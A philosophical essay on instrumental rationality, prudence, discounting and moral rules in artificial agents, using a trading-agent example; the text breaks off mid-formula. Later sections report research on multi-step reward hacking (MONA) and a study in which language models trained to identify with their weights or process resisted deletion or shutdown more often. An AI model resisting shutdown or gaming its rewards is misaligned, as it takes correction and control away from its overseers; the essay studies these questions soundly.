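# Moral choice, long-term rationality and instrumental rationality in artificial agents

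## The question, and what instrumental rationality requires

Instrumental rationality is the choice of suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. A traveller who leaves the house in time to catch a train shows it, and so does a chess program that gives up a pawn to win a rook. Nearly everyone counts it as part of practical reason, the kind of reason that bears on what to do, but philosophers dispute whether it is the whole. On one view, agents can use reason to find means to their ends but not to determine which ends to have, so they have reason to be moral only if they already want something that morality serves. On the opposing view, there is also a law of reason that applies to every rational agent, whatever it wants. Philosophers have mostly argued about this with human beings in mind, but the dispute now bears on artificial agents too, because engineers commonly design and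 describe them as choosers of good means to given ends, and people would like to know whether such a machine could also be honest.

Suppose two trading agents, programs that buy and sell for their owners, agree that the buyer will send money and the seller will send goods. Each can keep its side of the bargain or default. The table gives the seller's gain first and the buyer's second.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer defaults |
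|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Seller defaults | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose for now that each agent cares only about these gains. Each then does better by defaulting, since it gains 5 rather than 3 if its partner is honest, and 1 rather than 0 if its partner defaults. But if both default, each gains only 1, when honest exchange would have given each of them 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the buyer pays in advance, so that only the seller still has a choice. The seller gains 3 if it ships the goods and 5 if it keeps the money and ships nothing.

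A seller that acts on its present want keeps the money without shipping, while a prudent seller also considers its later interests. If this buyer would return after an honest deal but would default on every later deal after a theft, the prudent seller ships, because three honest trades bring 9 and one theft followed by two rounds of mutual default brings 7. These totals leave aside discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less.

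If the seller knows that the buyer is closing down and that nobody will ever hear what happened, it cannot expect return custom from shipping. A seller that still ships, at a cost of 2, is following a moral rule, meaning a rule that limits what it may do to others even when breaking the rule would serve its ends. Its owner may have installed the rule, or the rule may simply be a habit. A seller that acts on a self-imposed moral law also ships at the same cost, but it gives itself the rule, regards it as binding whatever it happens to want, and takes it to bind every agent in the same position. Prudence, a moral rule and a self-imposed law can all lead a seller to ship the same parcel. The question is how far skill in choosing means can move an agent from acting on its present wants towards acting on such a law.

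### Ends, means and expected utility

An agent here is anything that chooses among acts based on what it wants and believes. An end is something it tries to bring about, and a final end is one it pursues for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers often count anything that may help bring about an end as a means. Its examples are flicking a switch, which causes a room to light up; playing one measure, which is part of playing the sonata; and registering for a conference, which meets a condition for attending it. For the seller, packing the goods, choosing a courier and answering the buyer's messages are all means.

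Means seldom guarantee their ends, so an agent has to weigh chances. Decision theorists do this with utility, a number that represents how highly an agent ranks an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility:

EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

If, before anyone has paid, the seller believes there is a 0.8 probability that the buyer will pay, delivering has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and defaulting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. More generally, if p is the probability that the buyer pays, the advantage of defaulting is (5p + 1 − p) − 3p = 1 + p, which grows as the seller becomes more confident that the buyer will pay.

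The usual justification for describing an agent's wants with numbers like these is a theorem about preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives its four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals of preference under small changes in probability. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with the same third one does not change which the agent prefers. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The theorem does not imply that the machine contains any such numbers, and it does not limit what the agent may rank high or low.

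### The means-end requirement

Expected utility ranks all the available means. Much of the philosophical literature deals with a narrower requirement, that an agent's intentions and beliefs fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely agreed that an agent violates this requirement if it simultaneously intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

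The detailed wording excludes cases that involve no fault. If two couriers serve the buyer's town, the seller can refuse either one without being incoherent, because neither is necessary. The means must also be something the seller has to *intend*. Shipping the goods will leave a gap on the warehouse shelf, but the seller need not intend the gap. And the intention must be necessary *now*. If a customs form is due next week and the seller can trust itself to sign it then, it is not at fault for having no intention to sign it today. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has noted that, with all these conditions, the fault may be quite rare.

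Here is a seller that does commit it. It intends to win another order from this buyer, it believes that it will win one only if it now intends to ship, and it does not intend to ship. It can put itself right by forming the intention to ship. It can also give up on the second order, or revise its belief that the order depends on shipping. Many philosophers therefore give the requirement what they call wide scope, so that it governs the whole combination and does not single out any one member. The alternative has an ugly consequence. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If the requirement told anyone with an end to intend the necessary means, and if rational requirements settle what one ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing. On the wide-scope reading he can satisfy the requirement by ceasing to cling to power.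 (Wide scope has difficulties of its own, and its defenders have not settled all of them.)

The requirement does not assess the end on either reading. Immanuel Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that the precepts a physician needs to make his patient healthy and those a poisoner needs to be certain of killing his victim are of equal worth, so far as each serves its purpose. A fraudulent seller that picks an untraceable account shows the same kind of competence as an honest one that picks a reliable courier. Calling the fraud irrational requires a claim about what agents have reason to do, beyond the demand for coherence.

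It is also not obvious why anyone should care about coherence. Michael Bratman grounds it in self-governance. An agent that refuses the means to its own ends is failing to govern itself, and we have reason to govern ourselves. Niko Kolodny thinks that coherence only seems to have authority, and that when we accuse people of incoherence we are pointing to something they already believe they have reason to do. For Raz, incoherence is a sign that an agent is functioning badly, which does not entail that it has a reason to be coherent on each occasion. Because this dispute is unsettled, we can't assume that "if you want another order, deliver" is common sense and only the unconditional "deliver" is metaphysics. Kant thought the first kind of command, which he called a hypothetical imperative, needed no special discussion. Several later philosophers have replied that an "ought" that depends on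 the agent's ends still needs an explanation, and may be no easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world than an unconditional one.

### Selfishness, short sight and rules

The definition of instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to be cold or grasping, although the word "instrumental" suggests this in ordinary speech. Suppose the seller gives the buyer's gain a weight of w relative to its own. Once the buyer has paid, shipping is worth 3 + 3w to the seller and keeping the money is worth 5, since the buyer then gets 0. The seller ships whenever w is greater than 2/3. If it cares about both parties equally, shipping is worth 6 and keeping the money is worth 5, so it ships. It is maximizing just as strictly as the thief, but for different ends.

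Instrumental rationality also doesn't require an agent to be short-sighted. In *Math for AI safety*, the utility function assigns a number to a whole trajectory, a complete course of events, so a gain in ten years can raise that number just as a gain today can. But instrumental rationality doesn't require the agent to care about what happens in ten years either. A seller that steals because its only end is to hold as much money as possible at midnight tonight has made no mistake about means. Prudence therefore requires more than instrumental rationality, unless the agent's ends already concern the future.

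An instrumentally rational agent can have good reason to follow rules. Thinking that it can't is a subtler error, because a maximizer seems bound to judge each case afresh and do whatever best serves its goals. Kant's prudent merchant keeps one fixed price for everybody, so that a child buys as cheaply as anyone else, because his advantage requires it. Rules also save thought. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Camara showing that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute the choices the axioms demand, so such an agent has to approximate. A trading agent with thousands of orders an hour may do best to ship whatever has been paid for without calculating at all, and so follow a moral-looking rule for an entirely instrumental reason.

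### Weber, Hume and Kant

The sociologist Max Weber gave the contrast its best-known names, instrumentally rational and value-rational action. Action is instrumentally rational when the actor uses expectations about things and other people as conditions or means for reaching ends he has calculated. It is value-rational when the actor consciously believes in the ethical, aesthetic, religious or other value of a way of behaving for its own sake, and acts on that belief whatever the prospects of success. The seller acts in an instrumentally rational way if it ships to win another order, and in a value-rational way if it ships because it values keeping its word.

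Weber added that the more absolute a person makes such a value, the more irrational his conduct looks by instrumental standards, because he attends less to consequences. That fairly describes how the unrewarded shipment looks to a profit-maker. But Weber was classifying how people act, not arguing that reason demands either kind of action. His value rationality is also broad enough to include the believer who obeys a commandment because God gave it, and who does not act on a law of his own making.

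David Hume and Kant disagree about whether reason can guide our choice of final ends. Hume argues that it cannot in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He holds that reasoning either traces abstract relations between ideas or discovers causes and effects. Abstract reasoning moves nobody by itself: a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what will pay his debt. Causal reasoning tells us how to get or avoid a thing, but knowing that a cause produces an effect will not move us if we are indifferent to both. The impulse to act must therefore come from a passion, by which Hume means any desire, aversion or emotion. And since only a contrary impulse can resist an impulse, reason can neither produce a passion nor oppose one.

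Hume's second argument is that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot be false or contradict the truth. A man is not mistaken about something just because he is angry. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and that we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when we choose means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgment. He denies that it is contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or to prefer a good that one admits is the lesser. The last two examples show that Hume's agent need be neither selfish nor prudent. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go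 with almost any final end, recognizably descends from this position.

People often credit Hume with the view that instrumental rationality is the only practical rationality there is. He may have held the more radical view that only beliefs can be unreasonable. On that view, no action is unreasonable, not even refusing to take a plainly necessary means to one's end. In John Broome's example, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so on this view he is not unreasonable, but it is hard to imagine a clearer failure of instrumental rationality. Read strictly, then, Hume's argument does not support even the means-end requirement.

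Kant accepts that requirement and adds to it. He sorts imperatives, the commands of reason, into rules of skill, which tell an agent how to reach an end it might have, counsels of prudence, which concern the agent's own happiness, and commands of morality. Rules of skill and counsels of prudence are hypothetical imperatives, and an agent can escape a rule of skill by giving up the end. Commands of morality are categorical imperatives, which hold whatever the agent's ends are. Kant holds that reason's true task is to produce a will that is good in itself, and that finding means to other aims is a lesser use of it.

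Kant's opening argument for this is not strong. He assumes that nature gives a living being only the instruments best fitted to their purposes, observes that instinct would have secured our happiness more reliably than reason does, and concludes that nature gave us reason for something else. Few readers now would grant the assumption about nature, and it has no obvious application to a machine, whose makers had purposes of their own. But the distinction does not depend on this argument. Kant asks whether a man in difficulties may make a promise he does not intend to keep, and notes that this can mean either whether the promise is prudent or whether it is right. Its prudence depends on whether anyone finds out and how much the loss of trust would harm him. To decide whether it is right, Kant says, the man need not consider the effects at all.

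### Why conduct does not settle it

An observer who sees the seller ship to the buyer that is closing down may ask whether the seller acted on a moral law. Kant doubted that any example could prove this, even of a human being. A man who keeps his word may secretly fear disgrace or some vaguer danger, and failing to find such a hidden cause in experience does not establish that there was none.

Decision theory makes the doubt precise. Suppose the seller's utility function subtracts a penalty k whenever it breaks a promise. Keeping the money is now worth 5 − k and shipping is still worth 3, so the seller ships for any k above 2. With k = 3, for example, shipping is worth 3 and keeping the money is worth 2. The seller then acts just as it would if it considered itself bound by a law, but it still maximizes expected utility.

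AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, because the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds the example of an "agent" that does nothing at all. The AI researcher Rohin Shah concluded that fitting some utility function does not make a system goal-directed, since systems that pursue no goal also fit one. A reply on LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, grants that this is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

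An observer who knows the seller's history and also what it *would* do in situations that never arose can discard many utility functions. If the seller learns that the buyer will never return, a merely prudent seller will reveal itself. If the prize for theft rises from 5 to 500, a seller with a penalty of 3 will take it. But no test of this kind can separate a seller that holds itself to a law from one whose penalty is large enough to outweigh every temptation on offer.

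If no bribe could overcome an agent's rule against breaking promises, the penalty for breaking one must be infinite, which makes it hard to describe the agent as maximizing expected utility. Even the smallest chance of breaking a promise then outweighs any gain, so the agent's preference reverses when that chance rises from zero to one in a trillion. The continuity axiom rules out such jumps, so an agent with an absolute rule is not an expected-utility maximizer by the standard axioms. However, a large enough finite penalty will still fit any finite record of its choices.

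Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about "consequentializing" theories. The method in Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* is to take whatever a rule-based theory treats as relevant to whether acts are right and use it to rank outcomes. Under the new theory, everyone should bring about the best outcome, and the verdicts are the same as the original theory's, or nearly so, "in every possible world", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies. James Dreier's Extensional Equivalence Thesis, discussed in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, is that every plausible moral view has such a counterpart. Campbell Brown denies this for some theories, and *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* denies it for Kantian ethics. It argues that the procedure either omits features that Kantians consider relevant to judging the act, or includes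 them and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. So the most anyone should claim is that "almost any" rule-following can be redescribed as pursuing the best outcome.

If the two sellers act alike in every test, the difference between them has to lie in what justifies the rule for each. The seller with the penalty ships because breaking a promise ranks low and it avoids what ranks low, and the explanation ends there. For the seller with the law, breaking a promise ranks low *because* the law forbids it, and the ranking only records this. If the penalty were deleted from their code, the first seller would have no reason left to ship, while the second would still hold that it must and would regard the edited ranking as a mistake. Whether any machine could relate to a rule as the second seller does is a separate question, but it concerns how the agent reasons and what it would revise,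 so someone could in principle look for evidence there, though not in a delivery log. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face a familiar version of this difficulty when they try to infer an agent's effective utility function from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* describes a theory that could predict that function from the way the agent was trained as an important advance still to come.

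In *Explaining Why Instrumental Rationality is Insufficient for Ethical Behavior*, Tardif, Beaudoin and Peterson (2026) claim that maximizing expected utility is not enough for ethical conduct. They address designers who hope to use the theory of rational choice to build "artificial moral agents", machines with explicit moral coding that can apply ethical guidelines in new contexts. In their abstract they urge these designers to add epistemic rationality, which concerns how an agent forms its beliefs. Since some utility function will produce almost any behaviour, decent behaviour included, the insufficiency must be that maximization by itself fixes neither the utilities nor the probabilities. Peterson (2023), in *Further Thoughts on Defining f(x) for Ethical Machines*, used computer simulations to argue that technical choices leave room for reasonable ethical disagreement even among people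 who have agreed to build on consequentialism and rational choice.

Epistemic rationality corrects an agent's probabilities. A seller that wrongly believes the buyer has cancelled the order and waived the refund may keep the money while correctly maximizing expected utility. If it also cares about keeping its bargains, better evidence will lead it to ship the goods. But a seller that knows every fact of the case and wants only the money will keep the 5.

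## How long-term rationality differs from immediate gratification

The prudent seller decided to ship by comparing totals that counted later gains in full. Suppose instead that a seller may discount later gains. Keeping the buyer's payment without shipping brings it 5 at once, while shipping brings nothing now but wins a contract worth 10 five steps later. Whether it ships depends on how much it discounts the contract for the delay.

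### The discount factor

Economists and engineers usually model the effect of delay on a reward's value with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value once for each step of waiting. A reward r that arrives after t steps is worth δᵗr now. For a seller with δ = 0.9, a contract that pays 10 after five steps is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9 now, which is more than the 5 it could keep by not shipping, so it ships. For a seller with δ = 0.8, the contract is worth only 3.3, so it keeps the 5. Both sellers may believe the same things and calculate equally well. Neither has chosen a bad means to its end, so instrumental rationality gives no reason to prefer one discount factor to the other.

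Engineers who use reinforcement learning, the training of an agent through rewards, ordinarily train it to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. They choose the discount factor, and a lower factor gives later rewards less weight. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the factor should ideally come from the task, because it is part of the task's objective. In practice, a lower factor often makes large neural networks perform more stably, even where the objective includes no discounting. An agent can therefore favor immediate rewards because its engineers had trouble training it with a higher factor.

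Designers may also make an agent short-sighted on purpose. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent with a discount factor of 0, so that it considers only the reward for its next action. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets reward through a series of actions that its designers did not intend. An overseer who thinks ahead approves or disapproves each action, and this approval serves as the reward, so the agent does not need to think ahead itself.

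Stricter standards of rationality do not necessarily fix the discount factor. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derives a form of discounting from seven axioms. One of them, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it takes the action that leads to them. The resulting discount factor can still vary with the agent's situation and action, and can temporarily exceed 1 as long as there is discounting in the long run. Its values depend on preferences, which in Pitis's framework come from the agent's designer. Pitis gives the example of a walker who values three paths along a cliff, the low one at 100, the middle one at 0 and the high one at 50, and who can jump down but not climb up. The walker's valuations of the various routes do not seem irrational, but no three-state model with a fixed discount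 factor below 1 can reproduce them.

Instrumental rationality does govern one part of discounting, the allowance for risk. Ostapiuk (2019), in *Human Now versus Human over Time*, quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who held that future pleasures should move us as strongly as present ones, "allowance being made for their uncertainty". Suppose the seller cares equally about all times but expects a 10 per cent chance at each step that its owner will switch it off. It then has a 0.9⁵ probability of receiving the contract, so the contract is again worth 5.9. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) extends this equivalence to discount functions in general, so learning with one amounts to preparing for a matching risk of not surviving. A seller that ignored the risk would be miscalculating. But a preference for a reward merely because it comes earlier belongs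 to the agent's ends, and an observer who sees only the choice can't tell how much of the impatience comes from that preference and how much from risk.

### When preferences reverse

The impatient seller with δ = 0.8 is at least consistent over time, because it discounts exponentially. It values a reward A after t steps at δᵗA, and a reward B that comes s steps after A at δᵗ⁺ˢB. As the rewards approach, both values grow in the same proportion because both contain δᵗ, so their order never changes.

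People are often not like this. In an example Ostapiuk gives, most people prefer $105 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but almost everyone would rather have $100 today than $105 tomorrow. George Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, attributes such reversals to hyperbolic discounting, which he thinks human beings inherited from their animal ancestors:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

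Here k measures impatience. A reward's value falls steeply over the first hours of delay and then increasingly slowly. Suppose a seller with k = 0.2 per hour can either pocket a customer's deposit, worth 50, or complete the order, which earns it 100 six hours later.

| When the seller compares them | Pocket the deposit | Complete the order |
|---|---|---|
| A day before the deposit arrives | 8.6 | 14.3 |
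| One hour before | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| When the deposit arrives | 50 | 45.5 |

Between the first row and the last, the seller learns nothing new about the customer or the order. A day ahead, it sincerely plans to be honest, and if it foresees the reversal, it would even pay its owner to lock the deposits away. The exponential seller that steals never planned to be honest.

Neither formula is a safe assumption for an agent built on a language model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later ($25, $55 or $85). Most models' choices, including those of several reasoning models, did not vary with the delay and the premium in the regular way that normative discounting predicts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same kind of forced choice and allows that a different class of functions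 may describe AI agents better than those fitted to people. Hypothetical dollars may mean little to a model that cannot spend them, so these results are weak evidence of how it would trade off real rewards now against later ones.

### Personal rules as bargains

People with hyperbolic preferences can resist temptation by staying away from it or by arranging a penalty in advance for giving in. But Ainslie thinks that willpower mostly comes from seeing the present choice as a test case for the choices they can expect of themselves later.

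Suppose the seller expects similar deposits in two days and in four days, and takes today's choice to settle all three. If it pockets every deposit, it gets 50 now and two later sums with a combined present value of 7.2, for a total of 57.2. If it completes every order, it gets a reward worth 45.5 now and two later ones worth 13.1, for a total of 58.6. Completing the orders is therefore worth more, although it would be worth less if today's choice stood alone. The later deposits change the result because they are so distant that waiting an extra six hours for the reward hardly reduces its present value. One later deposit would not be enough, since pocketing would then be worth 54.7 and completing the orders 53.9.

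Bundling choices in this way does not change an exponential discounter's preference. The discounted value of the larger reward is the same multiple of the smaller one's in every pair, so adding up the pairs preserves the order. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* accordingly treats the effect of bundling as a prediction unique to hyperbolic discounting.

Ainslie calls a rule of this kind a self-enforcing contract between successive selves, and compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each self keeps the contract because a lapse now would make later selves' cooperation less credible. But each self would do better if it alone could lapse. If the seller pockets today's deposit and its later selves complete their orders, the total is 50 + 13.1 = 63.1, which is more than strict honesty yields. So the seller has a motive to find a reason to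 treat today as an exception. A recovering alcoholic who decides to try drinking just once is looking for the same kind of exception. If she can't believe in it afterwards, she stops expecting to stay sober and loses her incentive to keep the rule. Ainslie cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers felt craving when they believed they had drunk alcohol, but the alcohol itself did not produce it.

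The direct evidence for bundling is encouraging but limited. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments, and bundling reduced discounting in three of them. In two of the experiments, some participants chose freely each time, some were told that their first choice would usually predict their later ones, and some had to accept their first choice for all later occasions. The suggestion alone lowered discounting, and the binding choice lowered it further. Ainslie concedes that the brain-imaging evidence on self-control is far from definitive.

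If he is right, an agent can reason from its own wants alone to a rule that it gives itself and keeps despite immediate temptation. Following the rule "Never pocket a deposit" would even look like honesty. But the seller keeps the rule for the sake of the 58.6, and it protects customers only incidentally. When a customer is closing down and the seller expects no more deposits from anybody, the comparison is again 50 against 45.5, and the seller no longer has a reason to keep the rule. A fraudster building trust for one enormous theft can use the same bargain to resist small ones.

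### Whether prudence is part of instrumental rationality

Ainslie's agent wants its later rewards, but it wants them too little when another reward is near. Other agents may not want later rewards at all, which raises the question of whether they are irrational.

Long-term rationality does not differ from immediate gratification on the view that only present aims count. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) examines this view through an example. At the start of a coffee break, I prefer watching one episode of a series to watching none, and none to two, because two would leave my work unfinished. After one episode, I prefer to watch a second. Later I return to my original preference. If I always act on my current preference and can foresee that I will, I don't watch anything, because I know that one episode would lead to two. Yet at every moment I prefer one episode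 to none. I seem to have lost something for no reason, which makes it tempting to call resisting the second episode instrumentally rational.

However, the standard shifts with my preferences. After the first episode, the policy that best serves what I now want is to watch the second. It is hard to argue that my successive selves should cooperate like neighbouring farmers who help with each other's harvests. If the later self is a separate agent, it never agreed to anything. If it is the same agent, it has changed its mind, and nobody is bound to keep providing a benefit that the other party no longer wants. Resolute choice, the policy of carrying out whatever plan one adopted at the outset, faces this objection when it rests on such cooperation. Ainslie's bargain avoids it because each self keeps the rule for rewards it wants at that moment. For the same reason, though, the bargain can't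 rule out breaking the rule when an exception is profitable.

The coffee break can be described in a less paradoxical way. Perhaps I never stopped wanting to finish my work, and the passing preference doesn't reflect what I care about. Then the second episode is an ordinary failure to serve my ends, and I can explain what is wrong with it without appealing to a bargain with myself. The paper favours this diagnosis, and it seems right for many human temptations, but it doesn't help with an agent whose most basic concern is the present.

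On the rival view, all of one's future interests count equally. *Prudence and Perdurance* discusses a related principle, the axiom of prudence, which holds that a person ought at any time to promote his or her own wellbeing at all times. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) counts the past as well. He imagines a man who achieves every goal of his youth and in old age looks back on them with disgust. Bricker would judge such a life by combining the man's preferences at every age into one timeless ranking. This is difficult because a person's acts help determine which preferences he will have. Bricker even considers it prudent to make oneself want what one will get. This might be the easiest way for a program that can rewrite its own preferences to be prudent. Bricker explicitly leaves open whether prudence is rational.

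*Prudence and Perdurance* describes Jeremy, a 13-year-old who doesn't care what happens to him at 89, and who wouldn't care even after reflecting under what he himself considers better conditions. If all reasons come from desires, he seems to have no reason to look after his 89-year-old self. Many philosophers conclude that prudence must rest on reasons of its own, which hold whatever one wants. The paper resists this conclusion and defends a weak form of the axiom on instrumental grounds: each stage of a life has some reason to promote some part of the wellbeing of every later stage. Even if that defence succeeds, this is a much weaker requirement than giving equal weight to all one's interests.

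Kant could classify the counsels of prudence as hypothetical imperatives because he assumed that everyone wants to be happy. Jeremy lacks the relevant desire. If we tell him that he must save for old age anyway, our command doesn't depend on his ends. Anyone who finds such commands mysterious in ethics should find this one mysterious too.

### From later selves to other people

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out that an egoist who asks why he should give up his own pleasure for somebody else's can equally be asked why he should give up a present pleasure for a future one. Sidgwick wondered why, if the self is only a series of experiences, as Hume held, one part of it should be concerned with another part "any more than with any other series".

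Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) argues for altruism from a similar parallel, between one's future self and other people. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001) sets out and criticizes the argument. Suppose only present desires give reasons, and a seller knows on Monday that it will want boxes on Friday but has no desire about Friday yet. It then has no reason to buy the boxes on Monday, when they are cheap. It may even have reason to do something on Monday that it knows it will have reason to undo on Friday. Nagel finds this absurd and concludes that reasons are timeless, so a reason one will have later already counts. He thinks denying this treats one's future self as less real than one's present self. Since other people are real too, he thinks reasons shouldn't depend on who one is, just as they don't depend on time.

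MacIntosh replies on Hume's behalf that an agent with orderly preferences generally has reason to keep them, because giving up a preference usually makes the preferred outcome less likely. The agent should change its values only when the change serves the values it already has. A rational agent will then rarely have the conflicts Nagel fears, and demanding more prudence than this would override the agent's actual reasons, now and later. This is a good reply, but it assumes that an agent's values change for reasons. Jeremy will grow old whether or not this serves the values he has at 13, and a trading agent may have new preferences on Friday because its owner has retrained it.

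In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that the self-interest theory is an unstable middle position. Under the theory, I may disregard your aims because they aren't mine, but I may not disregard my future aims just because I don't have them now. Parfit questioned this difference in treatment. If I may disregard aims that aren't mine, he suggested, I should also be free to disregard aims I don't have now, which leads to the view that only present aims count. If I may not disregard my future aims, then I should not disregard other people's aims either, which leads to impartial concern for everyone.

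This is why the parallel can't carry an agent from prudence to morality unaided. It puts pressure only on those who hold that an agent *must* care about its later selves. A seller that merely happens to care about its future can say that it doesn't happen to care about the buyer, and it has contradicted nothing. (Marcus Arvan's attempt to derive morality from prudence itself takes a different route.)

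People who think prudence is required usually answer that persons are separate and stages of one life are not. Marya Schechtman, quoted in *Prudence and Perdurance*, observes that it doesn't matter how closely the person who receives my pay resembles me: "I am only compensated if I get the money." When I save, the person who gives up the money later gets the benefit, whereas nobody repays me for giving to a stranger. My later self will also remember my plans and carry on with them. This is a serious reply, but in a human life memory, plans, body and compensation nearly always occur together, so we seldom have to decide which of them justifies special concern for our later selves.

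### Agents that can be copied, reset or run in parallel

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) compares a chat model's self, insofar as it is confined to one conversation, to a piece of text, which anyone can edit, copy and merge with another.

Suppose the seller's owner will copy it tonight, and from tomorrow one copy will manage the savings while the other deals with customers. If the seller steals this evening, the first copy has the 5 and the second faces two rounds of mutual default. Both copies inherit tonight's memories and plans, so the seller has equal reason to count each as its future. But the first copy's gain does not compensate the second. If prudence covers both copies, it already involves weighing gains and losses between agents who can't compensate one another, which was supposed to be the distinctive difficulty of morality. If it covers only one, the seller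 needs a way to choose between two equally good continuations of itself. Either way, the separateness of persons no longer cleanly separates prudence from morality, although the case doesn't show that the seller must care about the *buyer*.

A different problem arises if the owner erases the seller's memory every night and runs the same program each morning. The seller then forgets a theft that its customers remember. If having the same program and aims is enough to make tomorrow's seller a later self of today's, today's seller has the usual prudential reason to ship the goods. If shared memory is necessary, the penalty for theft falls on something like a stranger. Ainslie's bargain is also weaker, because a lapse the seller has forgotten can't lower its confidence in the rule. The seller would need a log it could read in the morning.

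When a thousand copies run at once, none is later than the others and δ has no delay to act on. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes to handle all such cases with one formula, in which an agent maximizes the sum of every being's wellbeing, each multiplied by its connectedness to the agent:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

An egoist sets connectedness, c, at 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every sentient being. Hendrycks wants something in between. He measures connectedness by the share of the agent's identifying information that a being carries, and divides the credit for each piece among all the beings that carry it. Two perfect copies therefore get ½ each. Shutting down 999 of a thousand identical copies loses almost nothing, but deleting a copy that has gathered its own memories loses more. Connectedness also fades as information degrades over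 time, so in his view the agent discounts the far future without anyone having to choose a discount rate.

The formula follows Parfit's idea that what matters in identity comes in degrees. Oddly, it also counts a copy's suffering for half as much simply because a duplicate exists. A customer who is a stranger, with no history shared with the seller, would get far less than the two-thirds weight needed to make shipping worthwhile without repeat business. Hendrycks's remedy is to give AIs deep shared histories with particular people, but this gives the seller no more reason to ship to the buyer that is closing down.

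Experiments suggest that training can quite easily change what a language model identifies as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version learned to identify with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, another with a single running process, and others with a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The researchers filtered every statement of a desire, an intention or a value out of the dialogues, yet the versions that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The versions that identified with a running process rejected its termination 52 percentage points more often.

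They also disagreed about copies. The version trained to identify with its weights agreed that an identical deployment elsewhere was itself in 70 per cent of responses. The version trained to identify with a running process never agreed, and the original models did so in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. The weights version accepted being shut down in favour of an identical copy 74 per cent of the time, but in favour of an unrelated system only 18 per cent of the time. These were written scenarios, and models might act differently if a real deletion were at stake. Still, the training only described what the models were, and gave no argument about which future they should care about. If such models ran the trading business, a prudent seller would protect either its file or its running process, depending on what it took itself to be, and neither choice would be a miscalculation.

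## Keeping moral rules because it pays in repeated dealings

A seller that cares about its later rewards has a reason to deal honestly with a customer who will return. Thomas Hobbes thought reasons of this kind could support justice in general. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues with a character he calls the Foole, who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking one may count as injustice, but he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable. In his view, each of us has to look after our own preservation and contentment, so we may keep or break a covenant, whichever benefits us more.

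Hobbes asks whether it is reasonable to break a promise when the other party "has performed already", or when some power can compel performance. The seller that holds the buyer's money is in the first position. Hobbes excludes promises made with no security that either side will perform, because he thinks they bind nobody.

Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a reckless act isn't wise just because it happens to turn out well. He then argues that nobody can survive without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so other people will accept him only by mistake, and he can't reasonably stake his safety on their mistakes. This argument depends on how much the defaulter needs other people and how likely they are to find him out, both of which game theory can quantify. It doesn't appeal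 to any wrongness in the fraud itself.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose the buyer orders every week but stops paying for good after a single theft. Game theorists call this policy grim trigger. After a theft both sides default, so the seller gains 1 a week where it used to gain 3. If it always ships, its gains are worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If it keeps the money this week, they are worth

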